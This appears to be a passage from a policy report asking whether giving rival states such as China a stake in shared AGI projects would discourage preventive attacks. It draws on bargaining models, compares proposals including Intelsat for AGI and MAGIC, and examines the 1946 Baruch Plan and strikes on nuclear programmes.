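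This is not very encouraging for inclusion. If AGI would cause an enormous shift in power, the model points towards threats of attack rather than payments. Payments would also be enforced differently. Spaniel's potential builder can respond to a broken deal by building, whereas a rival that has accepted a share in an AI project can respond by attacking, but only while an attack would still work. Spaniel (2016) identifies the same weakness in nuclear deals in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*. A state that expects to lose the ability to build has a reason to build now, because its opponent will stop paying once the danger has passed. By the same reasoning, a rival that expects to lose the ability to attack has a reason to attack now.

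Hardening data centres, as Burdette and Demelash propose, therefore both discourages an attack and removes the rival's means of punishing a leading state that stops keeping its side of the deal. Spaniel's other explanation for failed deals is uncertainty about whether a state can build or has already been building. An opponent who is unsure may sensibly make an offer that usually works and accept some risk that it will fail.

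In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe study when states agree to the kind of payments Spaniel describes. They find that a deal is possible only if the alternative is damaging conflict. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, even though it is enforced by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and keep working on its programme. Bas and Coe find support for these predictions in the history of deals over nuclear programmes.

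The first of these findings should carry over to AI. A leading state has no strategic reason to give 40 per cent of the future to a country that was never going to attack, so stakes offered to keep the peace will tend to go to dangerous rivals, which gives rivals some reason to look dangerous. The finding about timing probably doesn't carry over. A state building a nuclear weapon can ask for more as it gets closer to the bomb because its bargaining position is improving, but the rival of an AI project is about to lose its bargaining position and would do better to insist on a generous stake early.

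### Sharing the winnings of a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models how fast countries pursue AGI, not whether they attack each other. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. One of them is certain to get AGI first and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of catastrophe.

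The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost. If that gain is larger than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

Benefit-sharing would narrow the gap between A and B. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B, 10 for c and 0.3 for x, the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. This is more than c, so the countries race. If an agreement moves 20 from the winner to the loser, they get 80 and 40. The left side falls to 8, which is less than c, so the dilemma disappears.

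| Choices | Expected payoffs before the transfer | Expected payoffs after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 58 for it, 42 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 50 each |

After the transfer, a country that expects the other to hold back gets 60 by holding back too and 58 by racing. Any transfer above 15 would make holding back the better choice in this case. But a country that expects the other to race still gets more by racing, 50 instead of 42, because it faces the danger either way. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. In this model, that remains true until the transfer is large enough for the winner and the loser to receive exactly the same amount.

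The countries now have a coordination problem, and each needs grounds for believing that the other will hold back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that they need ways to verify each other's pace. The authors also extend the model to many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round and smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Call the return to each country C if both hold back, and F the return to one that accelerates alone. If the countries stick to one pace throughout, holding back is stable when

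((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the original numbers and a 90 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a round, the left side is about 0.67. A joint project could therefore keep both countries at the slower pace without any transfer of the final prize, if it gave them slightly more each round than they could earn by breaking away. Frequent returns that start early might do more to slow a race than a large share of a distant prize.

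These results don't cover preventive attack, because the two countries in the model cannot bomb, hack or sabotage each other. Instability between great powers enters only as one of the dangers that c might include. The model also gives both countries the same payoffs, information and view of the risks, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limits.

### When sabotage is one of the moves

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND paper, does allow the two sides to damage each other. It first models the United States and China in a game that they play once. They would get the highest economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates, so both choose sabotage.

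This suggests that a larger total isn't enough to keep the peace, since cooperation already produces the largest total in this game. A dividend that the rival receives whether or not it sabotages the project wouldn't help either, because it adds the same amount to both choices. A stake can change the outcome only if the rival loses it by committing sabotage. Unless the sabotage destroys the whole project, the other members must identify the saboteur before they can take its stake away.

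Most of the complications Root then adds increase the pressure to compete. These include "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and repeating the game. The last is a little surprising, because repetition is the standard route to cooperation in game theory and can support restraint on speed in Abraham and colleagues' model. But repetition helps only if both sides care enough about later rounds and can detect and punish a breach. A country that might win the contest in one round has less reason to worry about later punishment.

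Cooperation could become possible if both countries also face a risk that builds up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems or AI that escapes its makers' control. Root finds that such a risk could create conditions for a nonproliferation agreement. The two governments would then be limiting the technology because they both feared it, and neither would need a share in the other's project.

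## What would proposed shared AI projects give a rival state?

In the worked example, the rival refrained from attacking only if it was guaranteed at least 10 per cent of the future, or 40 or 50 per cent if it could attack with little harm to itself. Most people who design shared AI projects see China as the main rival. Few of them offer it a share near those figures, and several would exclude it.

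The most detailed design is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote in January 2026 and modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. The United States and eight allies would pool their money, hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. Four of the allies, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with the United States. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

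MacAskill wants countries outside the project to benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal its models, spy on it, race against it or engage in brinkmanship. He doesn't list attacks, but in a companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that outsiders become more likely to take drastic action against the first AGI project, including military strikes, if it might turn into a world government. They want outsiders to get major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. But they would be reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power, so China would get income, access and promises but very little control.

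### What "good standing" requires

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a country that stays outside the project can still be "in good standing" if it meets two conditions. It must verifiably not have tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission, a limit that the project could change later. And it must not have launched cyberattacks or taken other aggressive action against member countries. In return it gets:

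- a fraction of the project's profits
- the right to buy access to models that the project releases, and to trade in AI products
- a commitment that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a commitment to a fair share of newly valuable resources

A country that fails either condition loses all of this and can take no part in AI-related trade.

The condition on cyberattacks fits the problem of sabotage well, because a saboteur would lose its stake if the members could identify it. Taken literally, though, the condition might disqualify China from the start, because Western governments have long accused it of hacking and the draft doesn't specify how far back to look.

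China would give up much more under the condition on training. It would have to stop its own companies from building frontier models, which are its best protection if the project turns against it. It would then depend on the promises it had received in exchange.

### About 1 per cent

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. A reserve of 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

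Countries share half of the reserve equally and the other half in proportion to population. China has about 1.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 17 per cent, so it would get roughly 0.86 per cent of the equity from the population half. It would get less than 0.03 per cent from the equal half, which some 190 countries would share. Its total would be about 0.9 per cent, or just under 1 per cent if the founders take nothing from the reserve. Every country that provides more than 1 per cent of the investment gets a seat on the board of governors, so the reserve alone would not give China a seat.

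MacAskill encourages China to join, which would let it own more. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make joining easier for China, although Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes that Washington would refuse. As an ordinary member, China could buy frontier chips and vote with its shares. If it bought all 23 per cent on sale, it would hold about 24 per cent in total.

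It still couldn't block anything. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the founders' 67 per cent is just enough. Everyone else together holds 33 per cent, a fraction too little to stop them. The major decisions include:

- when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights
- whether to turn away a country that is willing to pay and obey the rules
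- which non-members are in good standing
- how to enforce the treaty and whether to amend it

So the founders could end China's good standing, or rewrite the terms of its share, without one vote from outside their group.

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, but not in the treaty text, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The smaller founders would have good reason to insist on this rule. Companies can buy equity but get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes. That is 67.5 per cent, enough to take major decisions alone under the treaty text. The extra rule would protect Japan or Germany from this but would not help China.

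The precedent for a shared AGI project includes American control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, the satellite consortium. In the proposed AGI project, the founders would also have all the equipment on their territory, half of it in the United States, and would control the switches that can shut it down.

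### How far 1 per cent goes

A comparison with the worked example can give only a rough idea of scale, because the example's numbers are invented and a share of one project's profits is not a share of the whole future. In the example, 1 per cent of the future is worth 10 to the rival. If the rival also keeps half of today's prize and the 5 per cent of the future that it could hold out for anyway, waiting is worth 110, while attacking is worth 450. Access, trade and the promise about sovereignty would have to be worth another 340 to make waiting as valuable as attacking.

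Proposed shared AI projects might give a rival state much of what it would want. If AI becomes very cheap, most of its value could go to the people who use it, and access would then be worth far more than equity. The promise to respect the rival's sovereignty could be worth even more, since a rival that trusted the promise would have much less to fear from becoming weak. But the founders would both make that promise and judge whether they had kept it.

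A 24 per cent holding looks better because it would exceed the 20 per cent threshold that applied when an attack cost the rival 300, or when the project doubled the value of the future. But China would have to outbid every other buyer to get it, and the founders would have to allow the purchase.

Some of what makes the plan attractive to the US would alarm China. MacAskill writes that it "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". He also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. This could well make the technology safer, but it would also make the shift in power larger and faster, and Powell's model predicts preventive war under those conditions. The treaty is also only interim. A definitive treaty would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever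 came first, so China might have to renegotiate its share when it was least able to defend it.

In a footnote to a forum copy of *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have fairly muted effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI that does what they intend. If the effects of self-improvement are muted, a rival would also have less reason to attack.

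### Shares that a rival could buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more listed companies, probably American, develop AGI under government regulation. Foreign governments and citizens could buy shares, including those of China, since Bostrom explicitly welcomes strategic rivals. He suggests capping any one country's stake at perhaps 20 per cent. That is about twenty times China's part of MacAskill's reserve, although China would have to pay for its stake.

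A country's share of the votes could be much smaller than its share of the company. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 99 of every 100 shares were class A and one were class C, a country that owned 20 of every 100 shares, all class A, would receive a fifth of the profits and cast less than 2 per cent of the votes.

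Bostrom argues that his model would make attacks less likely because foreign powers could invest in the leading project instead of having to do whatever it takes to compete with it or resort to "desperate acts of sabotage". He relies on private wealth as well as national income, because officials and business leaders who own shares have a personal reason to oppose hostile action. This should matter more where wealthy investors influence security policy than where a few leaders decide alone.

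Bostrom doesn't expect too much of foreign shareholding. The American government might restrict exports of the best AI, leaving foreign shareholders with dividends but no access to the technology. China would probably keep its own AGI project even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to honor it. Bostrom thinks that shares might reduce the urgency or scale of that project. They might persuade a rival to abandon its project only in special circumstances, such as when everyone could see that racing carried an extreme risk of losing control of AI. Where countries want stronger assurances, he would add arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts, which address a rival's fear for its security more directly.

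The holder of listed shares can sell them, which weakens them as a deterrent. Bostrom doesn't discuss this problem. A government that planned to attack in six months could first reduce its holding and then have little to lose. But selling a fifth of the company would depress the price and give other governments some warning. If several companies were developing AGI, a rival might sabotage one and profit from its shares in the others.

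Bostrom also proposes placing some data centres abroad, mainly to make it harder for the US government to take over the company. If any were in China, the Chinese government could seize the machines if the United States broke the deal. That would give China a more secure stake than shares would, but American officials would probably see it as handing over the technology.

### One laboratory for everyone, or for allies

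*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a project that would give China a higher rank. It suggests that the United States and China might champion the project together, with membership open to every other country. One highly secure facility, in a neutral place such as Singapore, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else.

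All signatories would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. The proposal gives no figures for shares or votes. It also accepts that, for security, many states may need to join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. China could help found the laboratory and still not know whether its scientists would have access to the work it feared most.

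Hausenloy and colleagues aim to avoid a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody can control, and they don't argue that their design would prevent attacks. It would still affect a rival's reasons for attacking. Neither the United States nor China would have the laboratory on its own soil or a second project to fall back on, so destroying it would set both of them back. But anyone who gained control of the world's only AGI laboratory would have no competitors. If China suspected that the United States was about to take control, it would have a single, well-known target to attack.

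The name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, is used for proposed projects with very different members. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that his definition leaves open which countries take part, what incentives they get and how they make decisions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would give control to European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and might later admit others in lower membership tiers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is a plan for countries other than the United States and China. Neither plan would give China a stake at the start.

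Belfield (2025) makes the most careful argument about attacks in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which recasts the CERN idea as a partnership between the American government, its allies and Western AI companies. He deliberately excludes China, calling a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage and theft. Yet he thinks that bringing in allies would make China less likely to attack.

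One argument for shared projects is that they would reduce a rival's fear of a surprise attack. A state that can't win the AI race can accept American hegemony, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion that escalates from sanctions to strikes. It is more likely to choose coercion if it thinks one national leader might secretly decide to use advanced AI against it. A leader would find it hard to keep such a plan secret if it required the support of several governments and companies. A large training run would also be hard to hide in a joint project, because the partners would have to tell each other about it. The project could further reassure the rival by sending it edited results of its safety tests.

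In this argument, inclusion prevents attacks even though the rival gets no access, income or votes. China would benefit only from information and from the caution of America's allies. It is doubtful that those allies could impose much caution, because Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and only notify or consult them. They could complain or leave, but they would have no veto.

The partnership would also have a clear lead over any Chinese project and would help keep the best chips out of China. It might therefore reduce fear of a surprise attack but increase the long-term shift in power. Belfield accepts that adversaries could feel threatened and hopes to reassure them later through inspections and verifiable commitments.

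### Benefits without a project, votes without a product

Most work on benefit-sharing has aims other than discouraging attacks by rival states. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists motives that include sustainable development and technological self-determination. In a summary of the same report, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared resources and technology as an incentive for countries not at the forefront of AI to sign a safety treaty.

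That incentive would influence few of the states that might attack. A poor country with no AI industry may value cheap access highly, but it can do little harm to a data centre in Texas. The states that could attack one can often build good AI themselves, so they need the benefits least.

China has proposed an AI institution that makes fairly clear what it wants from such a body. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), the institution would be open to all states and would stress sovereignty and development. MacAskill's terms address both concerns, but a project in which one country holds 52 per cent is far from the equality that China's official AI plans call for.

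*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes much closer to equality. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and each could verify for itself that the other was complying. But the agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, so the two countries would share control of a ban, with no product to divide. Equal votes are presumably easier to offer when no one can gain a decisive strategic advantage from them.

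### An institution that members can switch off

Another approach lets members keep the ability to attack and designs the institution around it. A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would add an international computing body to MAIM. The body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few monitored sites, develop AI there and share the resulting technology among its members. It would also give states quotas of computing power that matched population and need more closely than today's distribution does. If quotas were based on population alone, China's would be about 17 per cent.

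A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could vote to switch the machines off. In an extreme case a single state could strike them, so the sites would be far from cities to limit the harm. One argument for this design is that it would help prevent attacks, because states that can all see and stop dangerous work should have less to fear from each other and little to gain by cheating. A rival would also keep its means of punishing a broken promise. But the design relies on every state capable of a strike to judge correctly when one is justified, and one mistaken strike on another country's soil could start a war.

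The designs differ widely in what they would give China:

| Design | Access | Income | Votes | Custody of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, China outside but in good standing | Released models only | About 1% of equity | No influence promised | None |
| Intelsat for AGI, China as a member | Released models and frontier chips | About 1%, plus up to 23% that it could buy | In line with equity, too few to block | None |
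| Open global investment | Subject to American export limits | Perhaps up to 20% | Depends on the class of share | Possible, if data centres stand in China |
| MAGIC | Scientific results, perhaps little of the core research | A fair share, with no figure | Not specified | None, with a neutral site |
| US-led allied project | Edited test results | None | None | None |
| International computing body | Monitored use under a quota | Shared technology | A vote, including on shutdown | Little at first, more later |

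No design gives China all three of a large income, a veto and custody of equipment. The two that specify an amount of income give China few or no votes. The MAGIC proposal would make China a leading member but leaves the division of benefits to be decided later.

### Would a stake reward threats?

MacAskill describes both benefits and pressures that could lead the United States to agree to a shared project. The benefits include shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Allies could apply pressure by withholding chipmaking equipment or closing their markets to American AI. Some countries could also threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States went ahead alone. He considers many of these demands far-fetched at present but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. He adds that the threats might not need to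 be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States.

If such a threat worked, other countries would see that threatening to bomb data centres can win a share in them. The research on nuclear bargaining raised the same worry. The new partner would also keep its missiles and could later use them to demand better terms. Under the 2026 deterrence proposal, which openly accepts this risk, European states would announce in advance when they might intervene against an AI project, partly to press the United States and China into cooperating.

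MacAskill's reserve is less open to this kind of pressure than it may appear, because a fixed formula sets each country's share. A country that makes threats would get no more than a peaceful one of the same size. The founders' seats go to close allies and to countries that the chip industry needs. Threats would gain a country more wherever the parties negotiate case by case, as they would over the price of the remaining 23 per cent or the number of Chinese scientists in a MAGIC laboratory.

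The draft treaty punishes aggressive action but doesn't specify whether threats count. If threats did count, states would gain nothing by making them, but the project might have to expel the states it most needed to satisfy.

By Fearon's logic, China's ability to attack would affect the terms even if Beijing never made a threat, so a leading state can't avoid the problem by refusing all concessions to dangerous rivals. It can, however, choose when to make its offer. If it offers everyone the same terms before anyone threatens it, it may give up no more than it would under pressure, and other states will have less reason to think that threats will get them a share.

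## What did the 1946 plan to share atomic energy show?

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed that an international authority take over every activity that could lead to a bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own bomb. Neither country attacked the other's programme.

### Why the planners gave up on inspection

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led much of their thinking. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

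The consultants started from the idea most people had in mind, that countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Within weeks they unanimously abandoned it. A reactor built for power can also make plutonium for bombs, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors. People who only inspected would soon know less than the engineers they watched. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

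They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies and run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do the safer work under licence, such as making radioactive materials for medicine, and could later run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

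This arrangement would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would break the rules as soon as it opened, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants wanted such danger signals to come early enough for other countries to act. They wrote that if a country built its own plutonium reactor, this would call for "action of a preventative character" by an international agency. The plan therefore left room for preventive action, possibly including force, but tied it to a visible violation rather than one government's guess about another's intentions.

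### Plants on everyone's soil

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in. Barnard and colleagues expected any United Nations guard to be "little more than a token". For protection, they relied instead on a charter that would spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a great advantage. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know its intentions, and other countries could take over the plants on theirs.

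In 1946 all the large American plants were in the United States. The consultants acknowledged that countries that feared the United States could feel safer only as the Authority put similar plants within their borders.

This would have given the Soviet Union an unusually solid stake, with access to the technology, posts on the staff, and custody of equipment it could use to arm itself if the Americans broke their word. That is close to Chadefaux's solution to the commitment problem, which is to transfer power itself. Spreading out the plants would also have limited what anyone could achieve by bombing one.

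But a plant protects its host only if the host could use it to make bombs, and the faster it could make them, the less warning its neighbours would get. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, said in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

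The consultants hoped to slow any country that tried to make weapons from leased fuel by "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in something that made it useless for weapons until the country removed it. They thought that converting the fuel from one power reactor might take two or three years. Denaturing of this kind is not technically possible, though people believed in it at the time, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

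### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants, as he put it. He kept the Authority and the spread of plants across countries, but he gave private industry more of the mining and refining, and he made three changes that mattered more:

- **Penalties.** He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant. Zaidi and Dafoe report that this could have included atomic attack.
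- **The veto.** None of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have used its veto to protect a violator.
- **The order of steps.** A survey of uranium and thorium would come at the start. The United States would stop making bombs only once the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would sign a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. Only the United States had any then. Each country would also pass its own laws against violations within six months, as a newspaper reported at the time (National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*).

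| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch's plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, with a smaller role in mining and refining | National governments |
| First big step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | A worldwide survey of raw materials | A ban on the bomb |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage left to negotiation | Once controls are working | Within three months |
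| Response to violations | Early warning, so that others can act | Fixed penalties with no veto | National laws, with the veto intact |

Baruch and the Soviet delegates argued bitterly over the veto, though it was probably the least important issue between them. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war, with or without a Security Council vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

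### Who goes first?

The order of steps was a much harder problem, because any plan had to move from an American monopoly to shared control, and some country would be vulnerable during the transition.

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants designed their plan so that the United States would not be left exposed if it failed. They expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway, and they argued that the plan would speed this up only a little. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts the United States would have to reveal in the opening talks might cut a capable rival's work from five years to four. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have the plants, the skilled people and, for most of the transition, the bombs. This was meant to reassure Americans, but it made the plan look dangerous to Moscow. *Pravda* asked why the United States should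 go on making bombs through most of the transition.

Wallace put the Soviet case to Truman better than the Soviet delegates did. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards in the negotiation were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Under Baruch's plan, he said, the United States was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately" and would then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have pulled out after the survey having given up very little.

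Gromyko's sequence of steps would have shifted the risk to the United States. It would have had to destroy its bombs while a much larger Soviet army stood in Europe, and before anybody had a way to find a secret Soviet bomb project. According to a US government history, OSTI's *International Control*, this is why Washington refused to give up its deterrent without adequate controls.

Small steps usually help with problems like this because neither side risks much at any one step. For example, a country can dismantle its bombs ten at a time and stop if the other side cheats. Small steps help less when one side has to reveal secrets, such as where its uranium mines are, because it can't take them back.

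The survey might even have made an attack more likely. Wallace warned Truman that inspection could expose Soviet facilities, and Zaidi and Dafoe list help for a preventive attack among the risks to the Soviet Union. The danger was real in the late 1940s because American planners knew so little about where Soviet facilities were that they had great trouble choosing targets. International surveyors looking for uranium would have begun to reveal those locations years before Moscow got anything in return from a plant on Soviet soil.

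A better order of steps probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show some movement in the Soviet position. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Molotov, suggested to Stalin that they add an international control body, created through the Security Council. But two years later the instructions to Soviet diplomats still put a ban on weapons ahead of any system of production quotas. Many American officials were no keener, and some supported the talks mainly as propaganda.

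The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

Soviet leaders seem to have placed little value on their stake in the plan. It offered electricity, medical isotopes and scientific knowledge, but Stalin wanted a weapon. Soviet advisers also did not expect the Authority to be neutral. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn predicted that any such organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". His prediction was reasonable, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, much as the founders would dominate MacAskill's AI project.

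### The war that some Americans wanted

While the talks were failing, a number of prominent people argued for using force. The United States fit the theory of preventive war fairly well, because it had a large advantage that was going to shrink. Burdette and Demelash think a state guarding a monopoly on AGI would be the most likely attacker, and the years from 1945 to 1949 are the obvious earlier case for comparison.

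Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Henry "Hap" Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among the advocates, along with the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop. The political theorist James Burnham wanted to subvert the Soviet state and, if that failed, to bomb its military targets. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. An audience member at one of his speeches remembered him recommending a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

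In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union's nuclear facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. An offer of inclusion can evidently also serve as a demand, and a rival's refusal can then help to justify the attack that the offer might have prevented.

Truman never ordered one. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons, and most of them would have applied with or without a plan for sharing:

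- The war would have been terrible. Rough estimates had the Soviet Union occupying Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year, with millions of Soviet dead and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.
- The attack might not have worked. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, too little intelligence to aim them well, and an army that it had largely sent home.
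- The public was tired of war, and some officials thought that a surprise attack went against American principles.
- The danger seemed far off. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.
- Many officials believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without a war.

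The fourth reason was that most of American intelligence did not expect the Soviet Union to test a bomb as early as August 1949. Bas and Coe's model allows for this kind of misjudgement. Talk of preventive war increased after the test. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress were speculating about it for the first time, and such talk worried Acheson, by then secretary of state. The White House briefly considered a strike in 1953, after a Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with atomic bombs.

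### Catching up instead of attacking

The Soviet Union had even more reason to fear the American programme, and it responded by copying that programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, gave the Soviets information from inside the American project. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet scientists, drew up requests for the spies and judged what they brought back, according to the Wilson Center. The Americans also published some useful information themselves in the Smyth Report, an official history of the project whose publication Groves supported. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian.

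All this gave Moscow something like a stake in the American programme. It learned more from a working laboratory than it could have gained by wrecking one, especially once the Americans had the bomb. Moscow could also afford to catch up. By one estimate that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, the whole American project had cost about a fourteenth of annual Soviet economic output.

A rival that can catch up in time may have no need to attack. It helped that the United States, despite its frightening lead, could not yet disarm the Soviet Union, which had four years to catch up. If an AI lead grew faster and the project were better secured, a rival might have neither the time nor the access to do the same. Catching up can also give the leading state a reason to attack. Each month of progress made the Soviet Union safer, but it also strengthened the American war advocates' argument that time was running out.

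### What one peaceful outcome can prove

The episode shows that a sharing plan was not necessary to prevent an attack in these years. It cannot show whether the plan would have made an attack less likely, because nobody put it into effect. A working Authority might have calmed both sides. It might also have given American bombers targets, or set off a crisis when a government seized a plant.

Suppose the chance of an American attack was 5 per cent in each of the four years of monopoly, and a working plan would have halved it. The chance of avoiding an attack for all four years would then have been about 81 per cent without the plan and 90 per cent with it. Peace was likely either way, so we can learn almost nothing from the outcome about whether the plan would have reduced the risk. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly warn about drawing lessons from a single case, and suggest studying how the people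 involved made their decisions instead of relying on outcomes. That works better for Washington than for Moscow, because far fewer records survive of what Stalin and his advisers thought.

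## Have foreign partners protected nuclear programmes from attack?

The United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other's nuclear programmes after 1946, but states have bombed several smaller programmes since then. Some of the bombed sites had foreign builders, suppliers or staff, so we can check whether foreign involvement gave any protection.

### How often it happens

Fuhrmann's survey *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the recent attacks on Iran, reports more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Only two attacks between 1941 and 2012 came in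 peacetime (Fuhrmann and Kreps, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2012). Israel carried out both, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

That count leaves out covert sabotage. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility.

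To find out what leads to an attack, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all known instances from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear sites or seriously considered doing so. They included only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Their statistical analysis found that attacks, or serious thoughts of one, were more likely when:

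- the two states had a history of violent conflict
- the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic
- the two states had very different foreign policy interests

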